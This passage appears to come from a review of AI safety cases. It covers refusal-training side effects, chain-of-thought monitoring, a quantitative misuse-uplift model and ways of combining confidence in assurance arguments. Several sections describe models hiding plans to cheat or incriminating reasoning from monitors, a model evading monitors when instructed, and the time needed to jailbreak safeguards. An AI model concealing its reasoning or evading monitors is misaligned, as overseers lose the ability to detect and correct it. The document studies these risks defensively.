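Meng and colleagues tested whether any further training would also have raised the other risk. In four cases where a defence had raised another risk, they trained models on mathematics problems instead of applying the defence. The risk rose less than it had with the defence in two cases and fell in the other two. They then looked for neurons in the models that pushed the two risks in opposite directions. Across five cases, restoring those neurons to their original activity reversed between 21.5% and 94.8%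 of the rise in a proxy for the affected risk. They offer this as one possible pathway, and in most of the five cases it leaves much of the rise unexplained.

The study excludes filters and monitors outside the model, so its results apply more to refusal training than to the assistant's other two layers. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. The repeated runs capture randomness in a model's answers, but not how much the side effects would vary if someone retrained the defence.

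### Training a model and reading its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of harmful intent. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a safety case with two claims. The first is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without written reasoning, and the second is that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability the reasoning makes possible. The second claim fails if the model learns to leave incriminating steps out of its text, and the first also fails if the model learns to do the same work without writing.

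An automated grader might read a model's reasoning during training and lower the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not planning to cheat or by not writing the plan down, and the grader rewards both equally. OpenAI therefore has a policy of keeping the reasoning from the graders that set rewards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

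Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the models' reasoning during part of the training of several OpenAI models, and in 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its graders' scores, and that its models' results on monitoring tests stayed fairly constant. The reviewer largely accepted this but described damage that the tests could have missed. For one OpenAI model, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training examples. If the model revealed a worrying goal in 0.1% of those and lost reward each time, only 15 examples in a million would have taught it to stop revealing the goal, and its other reasoning would look unchanged. The reviewer put the chance that the training had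 suppressed something like this at roughly 3%.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough either. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's answers alone can also change its reasoning. Refusal training that rewards only safe answers might therefore make the model harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The overview does not give a cause. The news site Forkast links the change to Astra's architecture, which does some of its computation in a form people cannot easily read. Training pressure may therefore not be the main explanation.

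OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. To the extent that those flags depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, they would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught half as much of it. Other OpenAI tests point to better alignment, but a developer cannot treat fewer flags as evidence of better behaviour without checking that the monitor still works.

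### Repeating the tests

Astra also shows how quickly test results can become outdated. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found no apparent loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' lack of control over their chains of thought as reassuring. Both findings may have been right about the models tested, but a safety case for Astra could not rely on them.

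A developer who adds or changes a safeguard therefore has to repeat the tests of every layer that the change could have affected. New training can affect all of the model's behaviour and everything that reads its output. After adding a filter outside the model, the developer has to test the route that requests take and the responders' queue. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing on Astra. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to test monitorability, so others can run the same tests on successive models. Results are comparable only if the test stays the same. When OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests after Astra's release, it ran the new versions on Astra and reported those results separately.

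Small losses are easy to overlook. If a new safeguard raised the miss rate of refusal training from 10% to 12%, a developer testing 300 requests before and 300 after would expect 30 misses and then 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the developer would need about 3,800 requests in each test if the two tests used different requests. Using the same requests in both tests can require far fewer. If six requests that the model used to refuse now got through, and none that used to get through were now refused, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

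## From safeguard tests to a claim about harm: a misuse safety case step by step

Safeguard tests produce miss rates, but a decision about release depends on how much harm misuse would cause despite the safeguards. Developers usually add safeguards once a test shows that a model has some dangerous capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this practice never measures risk, so nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce it. The misuse safety case of Clymer and colleagues tries to measure that risk for a hypothetical assistant. It measures how much extra time a misuser needs because of the safeguards, rather than a miss rate, and then uses a quantitative model to convert that time into expected harm.

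### The claim and the threat model

The case has roughly this shape:

- Top claim: the assistant does not raise the risk from one class of harm above a set threshold.
  - Sub-claim: it could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to large-scale harm.
    - Evidence: experts' reading of the capability tests.
  - Sub-claim: with the safeguards in place, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
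    - The developer corrects the deployment within a month of finding that the risk is too high.
    - Safeguard tests give a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead.
    - That limit is below the threshold.
  - Sub-claim: the developer keeps the safeguards in place, or improves them, throughout the deployment.

The threat model covers only novices who each need at least two weeks of work to have any chance of success, and who make a fixed number of independent attempts spread evenly over the year. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make where a few answers would be enough to cause serious harm, or where there are many routes to it. If the experts overlook a route, the later estimates will not account for it.

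### Measuring effort

The developer collects the requests that a novice would need answered along the route and hides them from the team that builds the safeguards. A red team of hired contractors and members of the public then tries to obtain the answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the unprotected model's help it provides. The result is a curve, E(r), of the total time a tester needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

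An unmotivated red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The contractors therefore earn a bonus for success and hold no shares in the company, and the public participants earn money only when they succeed. Testers also get at least the information and resources a novice would have and, unlike a real misuser, can attempt the requests in any order. These choices should make the measured times shorter than a novice's.

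Testers face most of the safeguards together, so the time they take already reflects any tendency of the safeguards to fail on the same requests. But the developer measures the delay from account bans separately, and experts adjust it for illegal workarounds that testers cannot use. The AI Security Institute says that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes combining separate measurements. A developer who does this has to assume something about how the delays add up, which again raises the question of whether the safeguards fail independently.

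Published measurements of the effort needed to bypass safeguards differ widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher estimated that bypassing the safeguards on different companies' latest models took between about 30 minutes and about five hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two of four leading models failed for under $300 each, while testers found no universal method for the other two below an estimated $14,000. When testers use up their budget without succeeding, the developer learns only a lower limit on the effort required. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that rapid development makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on how well they work.

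### Converting effort into harm

The model calculates expected harm per year for an assistant with safeguards and for a world without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

uplift = R(with safeguards) − R(no assistant)

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage per success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attempts last. Only p(t) differs between the two cases. (The paper prints the curve for the unprotected assistant in its formula for the world without one. This appears to be a slip, since the uplift could then never be above zero.)

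Experts estimate p(t) for no assistant and for an unprotected one. The red team's curve supplies the third version:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A misuser who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests of an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time the safeguards add. The safeguards therefore delay the misuser, but they don't change the eventual chance of success for one with unlimited time.

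Clymer and colleagues put the settings behind their own curves on an interactive website. The values below are illustrative, except for the limit of three requests a day, which comes from their case, and the five hours, which is the upper figure from *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Input | Source in the safety case | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, a | Expert judgement | 10 |
| Average damage per success, D | Expert judgement | $10 billion |
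| Length of an attempt | Expert judgement | 4 weeks for half, 10 weeks for 30%, 25 weeks for 20% |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement | 0.01 percentage points per week |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using capability tests | 0.1 percentage points per week |
| Useful requests a day, Q | Expert judgement, using capability tests | 3 |
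| Time to get past the safeguards, E(r) | Red-team measurement, with expert adjustment for bans | 5 hours per request |
| Threshold for uplift | Policy choice | $300 million a year |
| Deadline for correcting the deployment | Placeholder, which the paper calls arbitrary | 1 month |

The average attempt lasts ten weeks. If a working day has eight hours, three requests add 15 hours of evasion to each day of useful work, so progress that took eight hours now takes 23, or 2.875 times as long. The chance of success here rises linearly with time, so it falls by the same factor.

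| | Average chance of success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10% | $100 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 1.00% | $1,000 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.35% | $348 million |

The uplift is $248 million a year, compared with $900 million without safeguards, so the safeguards remove 72% of it.

This result depends on the five hours recurring with every request. If a misuser had to spend them only once, they would be about 1% of an average 400-hour attempt, and the uplift would be $888 million. The daily retraining in the safety case matters so much because a safeguard that keeps forcing misusers to start again can reduce uplift far more than one that delays them once.

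Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, though a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) instead assumes that more people will try once AI makes success more likely, and doubles the share of science and engineering graduates who would try. If the assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example, harm with safeguards would rise to $696 million, while harm without the assistant would stay at $100 million. The uplift would be $596 million, about twice the threshold.

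### The threshold and the month after a failure

The example's uplift of $248 million is below the $300 million threshold, but the claim in the safety case is about the risk one month ahead, in the worst case where all the safeguards suddenly stop working. In that case, attempts already under way would progress as fast as with an unprotected assistant.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this by having a method that defeats all the safeguards appear partway through a deployment. Risk took three months to cross their threshold, so they concluded that a one-month deadline was short enough. The same calculation gives a worse result here. The uplift crosses the threshold in less than six days, and four weeks after the failure it reaches $509 million a year, because attempts ending then would have had up to four weeks of help without working safeguards.

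The developer in this example has less time to respond because the example starts close to its threshold and because misusers have some chance of success from the first week. The developer would have longer if novices needed months of work before they had any real chance. The simulation assumes that the new method doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic if people share it widely. The month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so any delay in noticing it uses up part of the margin. The developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and tells it to look for methods that other people have published.

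A faster response would help more here than another safeguard. If the developer restored the safeguards or restricted access within five days, the uplift would peak at about $294 million. If the developer instead added a safeguard that doubled the evasion time to ten hours per request, the current uplift would fall to $111 million and take longer to cross the threshold, about 17 days, but that is still well short of a month.

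### Changing two inputs

The next table covers the range of evasion times in *State of Jailbreaks* and a tenfold range in the number of attempts. Righetti's range for the annual chance of a biological attack by a lone individual or a very small group is much wider, from 0.1% to 8%.

| Uplift a year | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours per request | $74 million | $248 million | $743 million |
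| 30 minutes per request | $223 million | $742 million | $2,226 million |

The highest figure is 30 times the lowest. Cutting the evasion time to a tenth does about as much damage as tripling the number of attempts. A red team can measure the evasion time before release, but there is no comparable test for how many people will try to cause harm.

The average damage is also hard to estimate. Righetti compared several sources on the severity of epidemics, and most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out events that kill more than 100 million people lowered the averages to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much weight an expert gives to the worst events, for which there is little evidence.

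Experts can also misjudge how much AI helps. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of laboratory work. The median virologist predicted success rates of 30% for people with only the internet and 40% for people who also had AI. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, predicted 8% and 16%. They were much closer to the results, but even they overestimated the effect of AI. Overestimating it in the model would make the uplift too high.

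Central estimates from different groups can still be fairly close. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, AI able to coach people through the laboratory work and planning would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. In the survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. The two studies define the event differently, so their estimates agree only loosely.

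### What another safeguard can and cannot narrow

The model multiplies everything else by the number of attempts and the damage per success. If the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the uplift, regardless of the safeguards. Adding the extra layer that doubles evasion time cuts the width of the uplift's dollar range by more than half, but the uplift still varies tenfold, from $33 million to $332 million, as the number of attempts goes from three to 30.

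Measuring the safeguards better doesn't help much either. Suppose the tenfold range for attempts, the elevenfold range for average damage (0.4 million to 4.5 million deaths) and the threefold effect of evasion time are independent 90% ranges, and each quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve. Adding the log variances, the top of the 90% range for the uplift is about 34 times the bottom. If the developer knew the evasion time exactly, the ratio would still be about 28.

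Righetti's results are consistent with this. The estimate for AI with no safeguards has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. The top is about 250 times the bottom, even without any uncertainty about how well safeguards work. Righetti attributes the wide range for the risk without AI mainly to doubt about how many trained biologists would turn to terrorism and how severe the worst epidemics would be.

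Murray and colleagues' results for cyberattacks are more mixed. Nine human experts disagreed far more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. But across nine attack scenarios, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk. Most of the estimates in those scenarios came from AI models simulating experts, and these estimates were less uncertain than people's. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts estimated larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger.

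The number of attempts and the average damage don't affect the share of added harm that the safeguards remove, because they multiply the harm with and without safeguards equally. In the example, the safeguards remove 72% of the added harm if each request takes five hours and 18% if it takes 30 minutes, whether there are three attempts a year or 30. Safeguard tests can therefore support a claim about this share much better than a claim that harm stays below $300 million.

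Safeguards can reduce uplift to zero but no further. In the example, uplift reaches zero when evasion takes 24 hours per request, because a misuser would then do no better with the assistant than without it. At 30 hours the formula gives an uplift of minus $18 million, which makes no sense as a prediction because a misuser could stop using the assistant. A developer should set negative results to zero and claim no credit for making evasion harder once uplift reaches zero.

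Later work has extended this kind of estimate to other harms. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage they cause. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. To use this estimate in a safety case, a developer would still need to measure how much safeguards reduce it.

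### The cost of caution

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy but still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Their warning about crying wolf applies to the example, because cautious inputs compound just as cautious miss rates do. With 30 attempts, 30 minutes of evasion per request and the highest average damage, the uplift is $4.0 billion a year, which is 16 times the central estimate and more than four times the central estimate for the same assistant without safeguards. A developer who relied on that figure would not release the assistant even if the safeguards worked well.

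It isn't always clear which value is cautious. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting Q, the number of useful requests a day, at its upper limit. This is cautious when testing the daily retraining, because a misuser who can use more answers in a day gets more out of an attack before the developer stops it. In the formula for uplift, however, a high Q lowers the estimated uplift, because it assumes that misusers need more answers and so spend more time on evasion. Reducing Q from three to one in the example raises the uplift from $248 million to $515 million. A developer should therefore calculate the result with both high and low values.

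Anthropic set a larger safety margin for the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model than for those on its other models. A larger margin also tends to block more legitimate work because, as Anthropic notes, all security capabilities are dual use, meaning that defenders need them too.

Withdrawing a model is even more disruptive. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after a partner reported a way past its safeguards. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by verbal evidence, while the government called its source highly credible. The model was still unavailable on 26 June. CNAS argues that people will keep finding jailbreaks, and that the response to each should depend on how much risk it poses. The uplift model could help estimate that risk if someone measured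 how much time the new method saved a misuser, and for how many kinds of request.

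## How doubt is carried up to the top claim

The estimate of $248 million a year in the misuse example depended on expert judgements, a red team's timings and a simplified model. Anyone relying on the claim that uplift is below the $300 million threshold needs to know how much doubt these inputs together leave about it.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

The probability stated in a claim is separate from confidence in the claim, as in the weather forecast example. A better safeguard lowers the stated probability of harm, while better evidence raises confidence in the claim.

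Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish internal from external assessments of probability. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, so every step of the argument has to support it. In an external assessment, the claim is unconditional, such as "the software is correct", and assessors separately judge how likely it is to be true. A safety case can use both, for example by treating chance variation inside the argument and lack of knowledge outside it.

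Confusing confidence in a risk claim with the risk itself leads to mistakes. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million. The other 5% is the chance that the true figure is one in a million or higher, not the chance of a catastrophe, and the developer can't tell from the claim how much higher the figure might be. To combine both numbers into a single risk, the developer also needs an estimate of the risk if the claim is false, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments.

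### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and checking safety cases. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires assessors to establish that the argument is logically sound before they calculate any confidence. Each step must be valid, and the evidence must be strong enough for assessors to accept the lowest claims as true. The calculation then shows how much doubt remains in an argument they have already accepted.

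Suppose a claim C follows if a side-claim W and sub-claims S1 to Sn are all true. C is then at least as likely as all of them being true together:

P(C) ≥ P(W and S1 and ... and Sn)

If the components are independent, the probability on the right is their product:

confidence in C ≥ P(W) × P(S1) × ... × P(Sn)

This is the product rule. The sum of doubts starts from the opposite case, in which at least one component is false. The chance of that cannot exceed the separate chances added together. Writing doubt for one minus confidence:

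doubt in C ≤ doubt in W + doubt in S1 + ... + doubt in Sn

With three components, each at 90% confidence, the product rule gives 72.9%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 70%. With three at 99%, both methods give about 97%, because two small doubts rarely coincide. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both rules, but the sum of doubts does not need it, because the sum is still an upper bound on the true doubt when doubts overlap.

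### Seven days to take a system offline

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is that, after a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack appears, the developer needs at most seven days to detect it and take the AI system offline. It rests on three sub-claims, which are that detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five and the shutdown at most one. Each sub-claim has its own evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant, for instance that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one. Besides these six components, there is a seventh, the side-claim for the whole step, which is that the three activities follow one another without delay.

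Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three sub-claims, given the evidence for each. The side-claim figures below are inferred from the combined values that Bloomfield and Rushby later quoted.

| Sub-claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Combined by product | Combined by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% | 40% |
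| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| Staff take the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% | 50% |

Multiplying the three products gives 22%, and including the side-claim for the whole step gives the reported result of about 20%. Under the other rule, the doubts of 60%, 20% and 50% already add up to 130%. Since confidence cannot be negative, the result is 0. This means that the rule cannot guarantee any confidence in the claim, though the claim may still be true.

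Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components have the same confidence p, the two rules require:

- by product: p^7 = 0.95, so p = 99.27%
- by sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 99.29%

They think such confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, which concern how people and organisations will behave. A full safety case is also much larger. With 100 independent components at 99.3% confidence each, confidence in all of them together would be about 50%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.95% confidence in each component.

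The starting figures were illustrative. To get better ones, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method that uses AI models in place of human experts. The models would make separate estimates, compare their reasoning and revise. Others could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, but the estimates can still be overconfident. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, simulated experts were less uncertain than human ones.

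The three activities are not independent either. The same team and budget may support all of them, so if one is weak the others may be too. Bloomfield and Rushby showed that this need not invalidate the product. The sub-claims build on one another, and the chance that all three hold is exactly:

P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(shutdown, given detection and revision)

Assessors can multiply the figures without assuming independence if they estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier activities succeeded. The product can still understate the probability that the seven-day claim is true. For example, if detection took two days and revision took three, the detection sub-claim would be false, but the developer could still finish within a week.

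### A further premise or a separate reason

An eighth component at the same level of confidence as the other seven would lower the result from 95% to about 94.3%. The result is the confidence that every component is true, and a longer list is more likely to contain a false one. It does not measure harm, so a new safeguard that adds a component can lower the result without making the system less safe. If the original seven components already supported the top claim at 95%, the developer could leave the eighth out and still have 95%.

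A new claim lowers confidence if the argument also depends on it, but can raise confidence if it gives a separate reason that would be enough by itself. Suppose the developer in the seven-day example adds an automatic switch, and assessors are 60% confident that it works. If the shutdown now depends on the switch, confidence in the seven-day claim falls from 20% to 12% (0.2 × 0.6). If the switch has its own detector and can take the system offline when the staff procedure fails, and the two fail independently, confidence rises to 68% (1 − 0.8 × 0.4).

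The same safeguard can be necessary for one claim in a safety case and only an extra reason to believe another. In the 1,000-attempt example, the claim of "under 20 successful attempts a year" depended on the second layer, but the first layer alone nearly achieved "under 200".

By 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended the product or the sum of doubts for general use. Both rules give very low figures near the top of a large argument, and both largely ignore why a claim has several sub-claims. Their new method asks how the sub-claims relate before choosing a formula. For three sub-claims at 90%, 85% and 80%, the choice matters a great deal:

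| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem, with equal weight | Average | 85% |
| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Maximum | 90% |
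| Each addresses the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | One minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

A weighted average of confidence suits only some claims in a safety case. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example with two hazards, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from the other alone and 10% from other cases, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is a reasonable estimate of how likely the system is to cope with whichever situation arises. A release decision may instead depend on whether the developer has controlled every hazard. All three sub-claims must then hold, and subtracting their summed doubts (10%, 5% and 20%) from 100% gives a guaranteed minimum confidence of only 65%.

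The last row of the table is the most favourable, and it depends on the doubts being independent. Two independent lines of argument at 95% each leave a doubt of 5% × 5%, so together they give 99.75%. Now suppose that both need the same assumption, for example that the test requests resemble real misuse, and that assessors hold it at 97%. Each line's 95% already includes this doubt, so each is worth 0.95/0.97, or 97.9%, if the assumption is true. Together they give:

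0.97 × (1 − 0.021²) = about 97.0%

The assumption limits the result to 97%, however many lines rely on it.

A formula for combining separate reasons can also understate confidence. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing alone gave. But even if the methods shared all their weaknesses, the 95% from testing would remain. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

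### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call separate lines of argument for the same claim "legs". In 2003 Bloomfield and Littlewood compared a two-legged argument to a system that runs two different programs in case one fails. A leg can fail because its evidence is weak or because it rests on a false assumption, and a second leg helps most if it would fail for different reasons than the first.

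In 2007, Littlewood and Wright analysed an idealised argument with two legs, testing and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In one plausible version, adding verification cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left. In other versions, adding a second leg reduced confidence in the claim even though its results were entirely favourable. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this would happen when real experts judge real systems.

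A faulty grader could cause this. Suppose a filter is either good, missing 0.1% of harmful requests, or bad, missing 2%. Assessors are 90% confident that it is good. They also think there is a 5% chance that the automated grader is broken and marks every request as stopped. Two teams each run a different set of 1,000 harmful requests through the filter, using the same grader, and neither finds a miss.

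| Evidence | Confidence that the filter is good |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One team reports no misses | 98.6% |
| Both teams report no misses | 97.0% |

One clean result almost rules out the possibility that the filter is bad and the grader works. But even a good filter would probably miss a request or two in 2,000, so a second clean result makes a broken grader more likely. If the grader is broken, neither result is evidence about the filter, so confidence in the filter moves back towards 90%. On its own, the second team's result would have been strong support for the filter. The team would help more by planting some known misses. If the grader found them, the assessors could rule out a broken grader and would be almost certain that the filter was good.

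### Four ways to combine uncertain inputs

The product and the sum of doubts need only one number per component. Other methods use more information, and they answer different questions.

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | A formula for the risk and a range for each quantity in it | A range for the risk | It takes the formula as correct, and any links between inputs have to be specified |
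| Bayesian network | A diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities for each combination | Confidence in any claim in the diagram, updated by evidence | It can need many probabilities that nobody has measured |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Degrees of support for a claim, against it and uncommitted | A lower and an upper limit on belief | Rival rules for combining evidence give different answers |
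| Conservative Bayesian inference | A limited statement of prior confidence, and test results | The lowest confidence consistent with both | It can be too pessimistic, and depends on the prior statement |

Monte Carlo simulation suits the uplift model because the model's result is a quantity of harm. The simulation can show how often simulated uplift exceeds $300 million. It can't show whether the model has left out a route to harm, so assessors have to judge that separately.

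A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. Bloomfield and Rushby built one for a program whose tests depend on an oracle, the standard that decides whether each result is correct. The oracle has the same role as a grader in tests of a filter. In their network, an incorrect program had a 33% chance of passing the tests, largely because the oracle might be wrong too. The other probabilities imply 98.5% confidence that the program was correct before any tests, and passing raised this to only 99.5%. Adding a check on whether the specification was testable improved the oracle, which reduced an incorrect program's chance of passing to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they plucked the probabilities "from the air". They value the exercise for working out the dependencies and trying different figures, and they reserve such networks for steps whose sub-claims depend on one another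 in complicated ways.

Dempster-Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, a distinction that a single confidence figure would hide. Suppose a reviewer assigns 70% to a filter being adequate and 10% to it being inadequate, and leaves 20% uncommitted. Belief that the filter is adequate is then 70%, and the plausibility of that claim is 90%, because plausibility includes the uncommitted 20%.

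Combining several reviewers' judgments is harder. The theory's original rule keeps only the conclusions on which they overlap and scales the weights up to total 100%. Lotfi Zadeh showed that when reviewers conflict, this can produce a conclusion they all thought very unlikely. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that a filter's misses come from translated requests, another is 99% sure that they come from role play, and each gives the remaining 1% to requests written in code. The rule assigns 100% to code. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules but haven't agreed on one, which is among Bloomfield and Rushby's reasons for not using the theory.

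Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the experts. Suppose they will say only that they are 90% confident that a filter's miss rate is at most 0.1%. The filter then passes 300 independent tests without a miss, and the developer wants to claim a rate of at most 1%. The method finds the least favourable beliefs that fit the experts' statement. Here these put 90% on a miss rate of exactly 0.1% and 10% on a rate just above 1%, which gives:

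confidence ≥ (0.9 × 0.999^300) / (0.9 × 0.999^300 + 0.1 × 0.99^300) = 99.3%

If the experts had been only 50% confident, the result would have been 93.8%. The method protects against optimistic guesses about whatever the experts left unsaid, but it does not correct an overly optimistic figure that they state. The developer therefore still has to justify the experts' figure, along with the assumption that the test requests resemble real ones.

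### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, studied a related problem in software security. They wrote that no earlier work had estimated how errors build up across such AI systems. They cite two software-library studies that relied on automated tools without reporting how uncertain the results were. Later researchers found those results largely incorrect.

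Their pipeline has three stages. A classifier looks for vulnerable code, a second tool tries to repair whatever the classifier finds, and a classifier then checks the repairs. In the simplest version, the same classifier does both jobs. Its recall is the share of vulnerable samples that it detects, or one minus its miss rate. The share of vulnerable samples that the pipeline really repairs is:

true repair rate = repair tool's success rate × recall

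Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerable samples, recall is 80%, and the tool repairs half of what it receives. The classifier finds 800 samples and the tool repairs 400 of them. When the classifier checks the 400 failed repairs, it misses 80. Ignoring false alarms, the pipeline appears to have repaired 480 of 800 samples (60%), but it actually repaired 400 of 1,000 (40%).

The pipeline has two kinds of false negative: the 200 samples that the classifier never found and the 80 failed repairs that it passed. Mezzi and colleagues proved that, unless repairs always succeed, the whole pipeline has more false negatives than the first classifier alone, in this case 280 rather than 200. Their formulas imply that the total falls as recall improves, to 145 at 90% recall, which contradicts their statement that it rises.

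Published recall figures are uncertain. If recall could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the true repair rate could be from 30% to 45%. Mezzi and colleagues built a simulator that carries such ranges through the pipeline and applied it to two case studies. They assume that repairs never damage good code and that repaired code is no harder to classify than other code. Answers that have passed a filter may be harder to grade, so someone modelling a safeguard stack could not make the second assumption.

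### Whether the numbers can be trusted

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. When Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly, they often got implausible answers.

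In one example, the argument that a system was safe depended on the list of hazards being complete. The method gave 89.5% confidence in safety when confidence in the list was 85%, and still gave 86.4% when confidence in the list was cut to 0.01%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject the second argument as unsound before calculating anything. Their own formula also gives more sensible results, with 76.5% in the first case and 0.009% in the second.

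Another objection is that an author can raise the average by dividing an argument more finely. The plain average of two sub-claims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That answer fits evidence better than it fits a list of hazards, which an author can nearly always divide further. Fixed weights are a better defence, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the original sub-claim.

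An average can also hide one weak sub-claim among many strong ones. With 19 sub-claims at 99% and one at 50%, the average is nearly 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors would not have accepted the weak sub-claim as true, so the argument would have failed earlier. That answer depends on how much confidence assessors require before they accept a sub-claim. If they accepted one at 80%, the average would still be 98%, so a reviewer should check the lowest figures in the argument as well as the figure for the top claim.

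Practitioners tend to agree with the critics. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one, who had used Bayesian networks, was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

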